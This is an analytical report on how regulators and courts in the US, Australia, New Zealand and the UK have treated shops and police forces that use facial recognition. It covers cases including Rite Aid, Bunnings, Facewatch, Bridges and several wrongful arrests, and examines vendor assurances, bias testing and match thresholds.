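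The FTC did not name the vendors in its complaint or explain why, even though Rite Aid's staff had told a vendor about false alerts and poor images. It may have left them out because they had promised so little. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's earlier AI work largely concerned deceptive claims about what products could do, and it has charged other vendors over such claims. A vendor that disclaims all accuracy is hard to charge on those grounds. If this is the explanation, the disclaimers protected the vendors and left Rite Aid as the only party to answer for the errors.

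An FTC order binds only the company it names, as the law firm Baker Botts' *FTC Order Settling AI Bias Claim Outlines Some Baseline Best Practices* points out. The Rite Aid order therefore doesn't require other retailers to run a yearly test. But every retailer in the FTC's jurisdiction is subject to the same ban on unfair practices, and the FTC's guidance on the case told other companies that they needed to test, assess and monitor such systems in real-world settings. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order a "strong baseline" for algorithmic fairness programmes. *Biased AI systems face the music*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise treats the order's terms as what the FTC would expect of similar users.

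The FTC issued a policy statement on biometric technology in May 2023, which Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies* summarises as a warning that Section 5 covers such systems. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition nearly three years earlier. The FTC therefore applied a general standard to conduct that predated its guidance, so a deployer cannot assume it is safe because nobody has yet written a rule for its particular technology.

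### What has changed since

The FTC's leadership and priorities have changed since 2024. In August 2026 the agency announced that it would no longer bring claims based on disparate impact, meaning claims that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (2026) also rules out discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. A new FTC order like Rite Aid's is therefore much less likely to require a retailer to compare error rates by race or sex.

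The rest of the Rite Aid case does not depend on that theory. The FTC charged that the company had failed to protect consumers in general from false positives, and the new statement repeats the same test for unfairness. The statement also criticises several earlier settlements by name but does not mention Rite Aid. The agency loosened some past orders at the same time, but Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches ‘Disparate Impact’* (2026), which reproduces the press release, lists only three cases, all involving car dealers. The law firm Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* adds that state regulators and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims where state law allows them, and that a future FTC could reverse the policy.

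The FTC's other recent work on AI has addressed different issues. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed statement about state laws that lead companies to alter the outputs of their AI models, which is mainly a question for developers. In August it turned to retailers' own use of algorithms, but for pricing. Doerer (2026), in *The FTC is turning its sights on personalized pricing*, reported that the agency was asking for comments on the use of customers' data to set individual prices.

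Rite Aid liquidated completely less than two years after the ban, according to the newsletter The BL:UF's *The FTC Banned Rite Aid From Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* (2026). The liquidation did not automatically end the order, which by its own terms lasts until at least March 2044 and also covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns". Whether that includes a company that bought only some of Rite Aid's stores or records would depend on the terms of the sale. The FTC case page gives the status as "Pending", but it also describes the order as only proposed, so the page does not reliably show whether anyone is enforcing the order.

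Because Rite Aid closed, it never ran face recognition under the new rules. The case therefore doesn't show what the yearly tests would cost, or whether a vendor would disclose details of its training data to keep a customer.

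## How have regulators elsewhere treated shops that use facial recognition?

The FTC acted against Rite Aid under a general ban on unfair business practices. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have privacy laws that cover every face a shop scans, including those of the many customers who never set off an alert. Regulators there must therefore decide whether a shop may scan its customers at all, as well as how carefully it must do so. They have mostly dealt with the retailers. The exception is Facewatch, a British company that runs a watchlist for retailers and sends them alerts.

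### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

The hardware chain Bunnings began using a face recognition system supplied by Hitachi in November 2018. After a two-month pilot, it extended the system to at least 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales, then stopped in November 2021, according to Vladimirova in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The law firm Mallesons explains that software on a local server compared each customer's face with a database of repeat offenders and others whom Bunnings considered a threat. An employee checked any match by eye before involving guards or managers, and the software deleted unmatched faces after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

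The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner opened an investigation in July 2022 after the consumer group CHOICE reported on shops' use of facial recognition, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. In October 2024, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against the retailer Bunnings. She found that customers had not consented to the scanning and that many could not have known about it, because the signs were unclear and sometimes missing. Bunnings had no clear policy on managing the information and had not properly trained its staff to use the technology, even though it relied on them to catch the software's mistakes. Kind also considered scanning so many people out of proportion to the crime it was meant to prevent. She ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice, to publish a statement about it and to destroy the remaining data after a year, according to Digital Policy Alert,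 which tracks such rulings.

Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which partly reversed the decision on 4 February 2026, according to the law firm Gadens. Australian law treats a face image collected for biometric identification as sensitive information, so a business normally needs the person's consent to collect it. Bunnings relied on two exceptions, one for preventing serious threats to life, health or safety and the other for dealing with suspected unlawful activity. Both require the business to reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary.

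Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, says the two decisions applied this test differently. Kind asked whether the scanning was necessary, while the tribunal asked whether Bunnings reasonably believed it was, given the facts at the time. The tribunal considered whether the system suited the problem of repeat offenders, whether less intrusive alternatives were available and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. It found for Bunnings on all three.

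A test of reasonable belief is easier to pass, because a shop can reasonably believe in a measure that later turns out not to work, but the shop still needs evidence. Bunnings employees described assaults, death threats and incidents with weapons, and the company showed how it had considered other options. The OAIC notes that the tribunal also considered the size and layout of the stores, and the fact that Bunnings sells axes and other tools that customers can use as weapons. A clothes shop would have to make a different case, because it doesn't stock such tools.

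But the tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had given customers too little notice and had left the system out of its privacy policy. It also upheld her finding on the company's procedures, which it considered ad hoc and reactive. According to the ruling, as quoted by the OAIC, Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. This is compatible with the finding that Bunnings had thought about the risks well enough to justify the system, because managers can have good reasons for buying a system and still fail to plan how dozens of stores will use it. As Gilbert + Tobin suggest, a written assessment would probably have revealed the gaps in the signs and the privacy policy.

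The finding on training received less attention. The tribunal upheld Kind's broader finding on procedures but disagreed with Kind on consent and proportionality. Vladimirova writes that the tribunal supported all of Kind's findings except the one on consent, which slightly overstates the agreement but would mean that the finding on training still stands.

Deleting images quickly did not exempt Bunnings from these duties. The tribunal held that a shop collects a person's information even if it keeps the image for only a few milliseconds, a point Bunnings had conceded. A vendor can therefore make its software less intrusive by designing it to delete face images quickly, but the shop must still tell everyone who walks in that it is collecting their information.

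Vladimirova fears that retailers will now be able to scan people without consent by claiming that they face a risk and supporting the claim with statements from their own staff. Staff testimony was important in the case, but Bunnings also had to show that it had considered alternatives. A retailer with little violence in its stores and no record of considering alternatives would be in a much weaker position.

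The Commissioner did not appeal. She described the ruling as a "useful case study, rather than a green light", and the OAIC has since updated its guidance to explain how the exceptions to consent work in shops. Every retailer must still assess its own circumstances, and the OAIC continues to call for a "precautionary approach". Because the OAIC partly lost the case, retailers can expect it to read the exceptions narrowly.

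In August 2025 Kind also ruled against the discount chain Kmart, which had used facial recognition to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. The tribunal is reviewing that decision, with hearings due in early 2027, and the case may show how narrow the grounds that helped Bunnings are. Refund fraud is a crime but seldom threatens anyone's safety, so Kmart will find it harder than Bunnings did to rely on evidence of violence.

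### The supermarket trial in New Zealand

In New Zealand the regulator was involved before the system went live. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, Commissioner Michael Webster recommended that Foodstuffs North Island run a trial, monitored it and held an inquiry alongside it. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, with safeguards that Foodstuffs designed with feedback from Webster's office. Webster could therefore influence the system before it could do much harm, but he was also judging a project he had helped to shape. Mary Sagen raises this objection in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties.

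The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, and the system raised about one alert for every 130,000 of them. The trial's figures cannot give an error rate per visitor, because the system often scanned the same person several times and an alert that staff could not confirm was not necessarily wrong.

Estimates of how many shoppers the stores misidentified depend on how strictly one reads the records. RNZ (2024) reported that Scarlatti, the research firm Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, counted nine people whom staff approached by mistake, including two they asked to leave. Webster's inquiry found up to 13 cases in which the check by two employees failed. Sagen adds 104 cases from the inquiry report in which the staff's notes did not make clear whether the person matched, whether anyone approached them, or both. That gives 117 possible failures among 1,736 alerts, or 6.7%, compared with 0.7%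 for the 13 cases alone.

Sagen is right that the stores' records cannot rule out the higher figure. But that figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because an incomplete note doesn't show that staff stopped the wrong person. The ninefold difference comes entirely from poor record-keeping. Rite Aid's records had a similar but much larger gap.

Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to human error. If an alert was wrong, that is only part of the explanation, because the software picked the wrong face before staff accepted it. The shop may also have caused the software's mistake. According to Sagen, the inquiry found that Foodstuffs should have checked its watchlists for poor images before the trial, and that its failure to do so contributed to one serious misidentification. Staff who act on an alert can do little about a poor image that a manager allowed onto the watchlist months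 earlier.

Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harm by 16%, or about 115 incidents. It attributed roughly half of the reduction to staff approaching people and half to offenders staying away. The evidence is weaker than these precise figures imply, because the stores without facial recognition that Foodstuffs had planned to use for comparison stopped reporting regularly. The evaluator therefore had to rely more on changes over time. Sagen also quotes the evaluator's view that the system probably made staff more likely to approach innocent people, because they were approaching more people overall. If both effects are real, some of the improvement in employees' safety came from a practice that also led them to wrongly stop more shoppers.

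Webster concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. He cited the two-person check, the rapid deletion of other customers' faces, and the fact that stores did not share their watchlists. Foodstuffs had also raised the match threshold to 92.5%, with most of the increase coming during the trial.

Webster still wanted changes before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or extended it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner told the company to match its written procedures and settings to what stores did, and to keep reviewing whether the system was justified. Webster also expected Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected the software's accuracy and how staff responded.

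The requirement on skin tone will be the hardest to meet. The stores had not recorded the ethnicity of the people they misidentified, and Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reported that the company had gathered no evidence on whether its use of the system was racially discriminatory. In its August 2026 assessment, Foodstuffs North Island promises to address any bias it identifies but does not say how it would measure errors by skin tone. Better records alone would not solve this, because nine or even thirteen known mistakes are too few to compare groups. A field test with volunteers could measure these errors without requiring the stores to keep ordinary shoppers' faces.

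Only 67% of customers in a survey quoted by Sagen knew their store was using facial recognition. The stores now put large signs at every entrance and smaller ones inside, in English and Māori. Even good signs give people little choice in a town with one affordable supermarket, which is presumably why Webster put so much weight on the other safeguards.

Shoppers who want to see or correct their data apply to the store. People on the watchlist can write to Foodstuffs to ask for removal, and anyone staff have misidentified can choose a process based on Māori custom. If the company does not resolve a complaint, the shopper can take it to the Privacy Commissioner. The vendor, Vix Vizion, has no role in these processes.

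Few retailers could afford to repeat the trial. Warner writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the Commissioner does not expect every organisation to run one, but did not regard the result as approval for other shops to use facial recognition.

### Facewatch and its customers in Britain

UK data protection law divides duties according to who makes the decisions. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data. It must have a lawful reason, inform people, assess serious risks in advance and answer requests from anyone who wants to see or correct their data. A *processor* handles the data for a controller and follows its instructions, so it has fewer duties of its own, mainly to keep the data secure and help the controller comply. Two organisations that decide together why and how to use the data are *joint controllers*. A company's role depends on what it actually does,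 whatever the contract calls it.

A vendor that only maintains a shop's software is normally a processor, if it handles personal data at all. Facewatch also runs a national watchlist, and a shop that subscribes can receive alerts about people whom other businesses have added. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on a complaint that lawyers wrote for Big Brother Watch in 2022, Facewatch selected the entries for each shop by distance, from 8 miles in London to 46 in very rural areas. Biometric Update, citing a *New York Times* profile, reported that Facewatch licensed its face recognition from Amazon and RealNetworks, so it is both a vendor to the shops and a deployer of other companies' software.

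A shared list lets a shop identify an offender who is new to it. But the shop's staff may have only a photograph and a short description written by somebody at another company, with no way of knowing if the description is wrong.

A shop can also wrongly turn away a customer whom the software has identified correctly, if the watchlist entry is false. In April 2025 a B&M store in Cardiff refused entry to Byron Long, aged 66, accusing him of stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, as SmarterArticles recounts. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the error, because the software had recognised the right man and the accusation on the watchlist was false.

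Staff at a Sainsbury's store made another kind of mistake when they removed Warren Rajah after an alert about somebody else. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that they also took away his shopping that day, 27 January 2026. When he asked why he had to leave, they pointed to a poster in the window and told him to contact Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* reports that he had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to find out whether he was on the watchlist. Facewatch replied that he was not. Sainsbury's apologised and gave him a £75 voucher.

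Both companies blamed the staff, which is plausible. But the store could have resolved the mistake immediately by comparing Rajah with the picture in the alert. Instead it sent him to its supplier, Facewatch, which had not been there. Facewatch did need a photograph to search its list, and it is normal to check someone's identity before releasing personal data. Still, Rajah had done nothing wrong and had to give his passport details to a company that had no entry for him.

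The case also shows that an accuracy figure can leave out some mistakes. Facewatch claims to be 99.98% accurate at recognising offenders. On the companies' account, the alert that led to Rajah's removal would count as a success, because the software had correctly recognised somebody else. The alert for Byron Long would also count as a success. Only the shop can count these mistakes, by recording whom staff approached and whether they had good reason to.

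### What the Information Commissioner decided

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had investigated Facewatch several years earlier. In February 2022 it concluded that the company had not properly balanced its own and its customers' interests against people's rights. It listed eight provisions that Facewatch had breached, including those on fairness, storage periods, biometric data and the rights of children. Facewatch then sent further information and promised changes. In its closing letter of 28 March 2023, the ICO (2023) decided it did not need to take action, but said it would look again if it received reports of further incidents.

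Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said that Facewatch had begun to focus on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences, had appointed a data protection officer and had stopped vulnerable people from being added to the list. He accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose for using the data. The ICO later added a note that this was not a "blanket approval". Biometric Update reports that it also asked Facewatch to stop using the ICO's logo in promotional material.

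The ICO's decision on Facewatch gives retailers little practical guidance. The ICO blacked out most of the changes in the letter it released, so a shop cannot tell which ones persuaded the regulator. The ICO also judged the service as it stood in early 2023. Sainsbury's had the system in just over 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to add 150 more before Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*.

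The ICO also did not make clear what the shops are responsible for. In a July 2023 freedom of information request, someone asked whether retailers that use Facewatch are joint controllers. The ICO (2023) replied that it held information on this but would not release it, partly because it included confidential legal advice. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO expects organisations that use live facial recognition to be clear about who is a controller, joint controller or processor. That is hard for a shop to do when the ICO will not give its own view of the country's best-known system.

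According to SmarterArticles, Facewatch presents itself as the controller for the whole network and argues that this relieves retailers of the regulatory burden. *Fashion ID* (2019) makes that doubtful. In that case, an online clothing retailer had embedded Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The EU's Court of Justice held that the retailer was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, because it had chosen to install the button and benefited from it, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The ruling predates the UK's departure from the EU's legal system and still carries weight in British courts.

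A shop that installs Facewatch makes a similar choice. It also reports suspects and decides what its staff do after an alert, which involves much more than embedding a button. On this reasoning, the shop would share responsibility for scanning its customers and would answer for the reports it writes, while Facewatch would answer for keeping and distributing the list. If two companies are joint controllers, a person can exercise their data rights against either one. Sainsbury's could then not have met its duty by pointing Rajah to a poster.

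In practice, shoppers have to work out for themselves who is to blame when they are misidentified. Ian Clayton, whom a Home Bargains store in Chester wrongly identified as a shoplifter in February 2026, rang the number on the Facewatch poster and got a recording telling him to send an email. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a "dizzying lack of clarity" about blame. A shopper can complain to the ICO about the shop or Facewatch, and Big Brother Watch did so for Byron Long, but a complaint is a slow way to find out why a guard told someone to leave.

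### Where the three countries agree and differ

All three regulators expect a shop to make its own assessment even when it buys a finished system. Bunnings breached the law partly because it had no written assessment, and the British and New Zealand regulators likewise expect each business to justify the system for its own premises. All three also require the shop to tell customers about the system. The evidence on training is less consistent. Webster made checks by trained staff a condition of using the technology, and Kind counted poor training against Bunnings. The ICO's published papers on Facewatch contain no comparable finding about shop staff, though Sainsbury's and Facewatch could hardly blame the staff for Rajah's removal without raising the question of how well they had been trained.

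The countries differ more on when a shop may use facial recognition. Australia requires consent unless an exception applies, while Webster judged the trial by whether its safeguards made the intrusion acceptable. In Britain, the ICO accepted that Facewatch had a legitimate interest in preventing crime, and the company also relies on a rule that allows biometric data to be used for reasons of substantial public interest. The countries differ most on shared watchlists. Webster counted each supermarket's separate watchlist as a safeguard, but the ICO let Facewatch continue with a business built on a common one. A common list will catch more offenders who move from shop to shop, but it will also spread a false accusation to more shops.

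A supplier's responsibility to regulators depends mainly on what it does with the data. Facewatch answered to the ICO because it runs the watchlist. Vix Vizion has only limited access to the supermarkets' data, and New Zealand law generally treats information that an agent holds for a business as held by that business. The Australian rulings were against Bunnings, not its supplier, Hitachi.

This leaves a gap when the problem is in the software itself. The staff checks and monitoring that Webster required of Foodstuffs may catch some errors, but they do not improve the algorithm. Privacy law gives a regulator much less power over a developer that sells the software and never stores shoppers' facial data.

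## Can a police force rely on its supplier's assurances?

Police forces buy much the same technology as shops, but an officer who trusts a wrong match can arrest someone. Police also have more legal duties than shops. In Britain, a public authority must consider how a new policy could affect people of different races and sexes. In the United States, police need probable cause for an arrest, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime. The leading British case is about what a force must find out about its software, while the American lawsuits are mostly about what officers did with the results.

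### The Bridges ruling

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over its use of live face recognition. The force used NEC's software on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges said the force's cameras had captured him twice, once in a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. A lower court rejected his claim, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

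The ground that involved NEC was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, so a force can comply with it and still adopt a policy that turns out to affect one group more than another. But the force must first take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know about the policy's likely effects.

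Bridges did not prove that the software was biased, and the lower court had seen no evidence that it was. The appeal judges accepted this but thought that relying on the lack of evidence "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such problems. If claimants had to prove bias first, a force could protect itself from claims by never testing its software.

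South Wales Police pointed out that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree with an alert before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. More importantly, a human check does not show whether the software makes more errors with some groups than with others.

The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He judged that 98.5% of the people wrongly flagged and 98% of those correctly flagged were "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. But he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system deletes those people's data almost immediately.

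His percentages imply that the system wrongly flagged about 205 white people and 3 others. Whether that suggests bias depends on who was in the crowd:

| Share of passers-by who were not white | False alert rate for them, compared with white people |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 3 times as high |
| 1.5% | About the same |
| 6% | Less than a quarter as high |

The same 208 errors could therefore come from a system biased in either direction or from an unbiased one. The police needed a separate test because they could not have recovered the missing figures from their records, as the data was deleted to protect privacy.

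Paul Roberts, who ran NEC's face recognition business in Britain, said in evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that nobody could rule out bias from such a general description.

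The judges did not decide which of them was right. They found that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. It had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges sued. NEC's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but the force still had to discharge its "own, non-delegable, duty". The force was still running a trial, but the Court of Appeal thought this made it all the more important to gather such information before or during the trial.

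A non-delegable duty stays with its holder even when someone else does the work. South Wales Police could have paid a laboratory to run the test, but it would still have had to obtain and consider the results. The force may not have needed NEC's confidential information, because a test on volunteers measures unequal errors directly. Jain wanted to examine the training data, but software trained on a balanced set of faces can still make unequal errors. The judges' reference to independent verification allowed for a test on volunteers.

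The judges did not say how large a test should be or how big a difference between groups would be acceptable, only that the force had not done all it reasonably could. They declared that the force had breached the equality duty, privacy rights and data protection law, and both sides agreed that Bridges needed no other remedy. NEC was not a party, and the ruling placed no new obligations on it. Shops are generally outside the equality duty too, because it applies to public authorities and others carrying out public functions.

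### What testing found

Mansfield's field test of NEC's software in London and Cardiff later provided the kind of evidence the judges had found missing. It also showed why a supplier's general assurance isn't enough. Mansfield found a significant racial imbalance in false matches only at lower match thresholds. Even if everything Roberts said about the training data was true, the police would still not have known which threshold to use. The study tested a newer version of the software, so it couldn't show whether the version that scanned Bridges was biased.

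Essex Police, which uses software from the Israeli company Corsight, had a different problem. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had actors walk past the force's cameras, and the system recognised Black people on the watchlist significantly more often than others on it. The Information Commissioner's Office disclosed in 2026 that the force had paused its deployments. Essex said that a second study had found no significant bias, and that the force had worked with the supplier before deciding to resume. The disparity in the first study meant that a wanted Black person was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person, not that more innocent Black people would be falsely accused, so a test that counted only false alerts would have missed it.

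### Known bias in the Police National Database

Senior officers knew about the bias in the case of the UK's Police National Database, and the main question was how they responded. Police across the country use the database to search for an unknown suspect from a still picture, such as a CCTV image. The software ranks the stored faces by how closely they resemble the picture. In its report on another algorithm, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) explains that such a search generally has adjustable settings for the number of faces it returns and the match threshold they must reach.

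The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned an independent test in winter 2023, according to its summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested how accurately and fairly the Cognitec algorithm then in use worked. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return a face, was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The laboratory found the disparity only in a "limited set of circumstances", so these figures do not apply to every search.

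Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The software was also more likely to suggest wrong matches for women and for people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, responded by ordering a higher match threshold. This cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces argued against the change because it gave them fewer leads, and the council reversed it the following month.

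For every 1,000 searches, that means the number with a possible match fell from 560 to 140. The forces had good reason to want the other 420, since some would have led to the right person. But the drop alone does not show how many useful matches the police lost. To judge that, the council needed to know how often investigators had confirmed matches that scored between the old threshold and the new one, and for which groups.

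The government had obtained an independent test, and a police body chose the threshold knowing that it affected some groups more than others, so Cognitec's assurances had little to do with this decision. *Bridges* requires an authority to find out about bias and give it proper weight, but does not automatically require it to choose the fairest setting. Someone the police wrongly investigated might have a discrimination claim under other parts of the Equality Act, but would first have to learn that a face search had started the investigation.

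Outside scrutiny also came late. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had by then known for more than a year. Speaking for the officials who oversee local forces, Preston, Lowe and colleagues called the "in-built bias" concerning in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* and criticised how the police had introduced the technology.

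The Home Office has handled the replacement better by commissioning tests first. Its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the laboratory tested an algorithm from the French company Idemia ahead of the planned national matching service. The forces will still need to know which threshold the laboratory tested and whether the new service uses the same one.

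### When the supplier's product is unlawful

Regulators in Sweden and Canada held the police responsible for using a supplier's search engine, over the legality of its data rather than its accuracy. The supplier, an American company called Clearview AI, built the search engine by copying billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. Regulators in several countries have also acted against the company itself.

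In February 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor. Some employees had used Clearview on their own initiative and without authorisation, and the police had not carried out the data protection assessment the law required. The regulator blamed the police as an organisation for failing to prevent the unauthorised use.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June 2021 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the federal Privacy Act by obtaining personal information from Clearview, because the company had collected it unlawfully. The force disagreed that it had a duty to check whether its supplier had obeyed the law, but it accepted the Commissioner's recommendations for better controls. Although a force cannot realistically trace every photograph in a supplier's database, it would have discovered the problem by asking Clearview where the photographs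 came from, because the company's whole service depended on collecting them without consent.

### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

American courts have heard several claims from people arrested after a wrong face recognition match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A face search on a security camera image had returned his photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft had then picked him from a photo line-up. Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective.

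Judge Laurie Michelson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan closed the case in June 2024 with a *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*. Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, and did not admit liability. The city also agreed to follow detailed rules on face searches and line-ups.

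Officers may request a search only for certain serious crimes, including robbery, sexual assault, homicide and some home burglaries. A shop theft like the one in Williams's case would normally not qualify. The examiner must describe the picture's quality and reject the request if the picture is unsuitable. If the search produces a lead, another examiner and a supervisor must approve it.

The investigator then receives a report that must accompany any warrant request. It includes the original picture and any enhanced versions, and lists anything that could make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a face turned to one side. It must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. This number could expose a weak lead, because if the software picked out one old photograph and missed five recent ones, the resemblance may be accidental.

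The most important rule is that police may not arrest someone or seek a warrant based only on a match, even if a line-up supports it. They must also have independent, reliable evidence. They need an independent reason to hold a line-up, and may show it only to an eyewitness. The officer who presents the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, and must show them one at a time.

Detroit also had to train its officers and audit earlier cases. The audit covers searches logged from February 2017 that led to an arrest or warrant by 10 August 2023. If the police find an arrest made without independent evidence, they must notify the prosecutor. They had 180 days to complete the audit, so it should have been finished around the end of 2024. The audit clause does not require them to publish the results or tell the people they arrested, so those people may never learn that their case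 rested on a face search.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the police may not weaken the new protections before then. The agreement places duties only on the police, so the software's supplier does not have to disclose error rates or improve the product. This is a reasonable way to settle a case about a bad investigation, and the rules work even when nobody knows how accurate the software is. But they do not by themselves make wrong matches less frequent.

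### The arrests in Jacksonville

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest that Detroit's rules would probably have prevented. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represents him. This account comes mainly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so it gives his side of a case no court has yet decided.

In November 2023 a man in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's with him. A local officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The local police apparently sent these photographs to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

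The 93% was a similarity score, like the one in the New Zealand supermarkets, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The system, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in ten million, a search of that many images would still return about four wrong faces on average. If the real suspect is not in the database, every face the system returns is wrong.

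The investigator called Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a distinctive scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a "regular customer". A search of licence plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the date of the incident. According to the ACLU, the investigator left all of this out of his application for an arrest warrant. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

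| Detroit's rule | What the ACLU alleges in Dillon's case |
|---|---|
| The examiner rejects unsuitable pictures | The sergeant did not check the quality of the pictures |
| Another examiner and a supervisor approve the lead | Nobody reviewed the result |
| The report warns that a lead is not an identification | The sergeant wrote of a "93% match" without any warning |
| Only an eyewitness may view a line-up | The manager viewed it, though she had not witnessed the encounter itself |
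| An arrest needs further independent evidence | The investigator relied on the search and the line-up |

The complaint presents several of these points as beliefs rather than established facts, including the claims that there was no warning and no quality check. Internal emails and search records could confirm or contradict them.

Jacksonville police also used a face search to identify Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, as a suspect in a car theft. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that officers described him to his wife as an "85% match" and that the victim picked him from a photo line-up. Timecards later proved he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 more in Jacksonville, and lost his job and his home before prosecutors dropped the charges in May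 2026.

The ACLU dates Richardson's arrest to March 2026, about eight months after the station first reported on Dillon. The warrant may be older, but police still had months to review open cases that began with a face search. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another wrongful arrest by Jacksonville officers, which cost a 38-year-old man $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter.

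### Is a match only a lead?

Police usually answer such cases by saying a match is only a lead. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer came to him with a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES for agencies across Florida, went further, insisting that results are "never matches" and that only the officer who decides to make an arrest is liable, as WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports.

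This accurately describes what the software can do, and it is a reasonable division of work, because the officer on the case can check an alibi and the supplier cannot. But Dillon was arrested even though Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that results were "strictly investigative leads". Officers there could truthfully say that they hadn't relied on the match alone, because they had also held a line-up.

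The trouble is that a line-up based on a face search is not independent evidence. The software chooses people because they look like the culprit, so an innocent person it selects will probably resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does. Suppose a search result has a 25% chance of being the right person, and a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. An innocent suspect with no special resemblance might be picked 10% of the time, and a close lookalike 40% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that he is the culprit becomes:

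- With no special resemblance: (0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 67%
- With a close lookalike: (0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40) ≈ 33%

A witness's identification, normally strong evidence, adds very little when the software has already found a lookalike. Police say two witnesses picked Dillon, Biometric Update reports, but the complaint describes only one. A second identification would raise the 33% in this example to only 43%.

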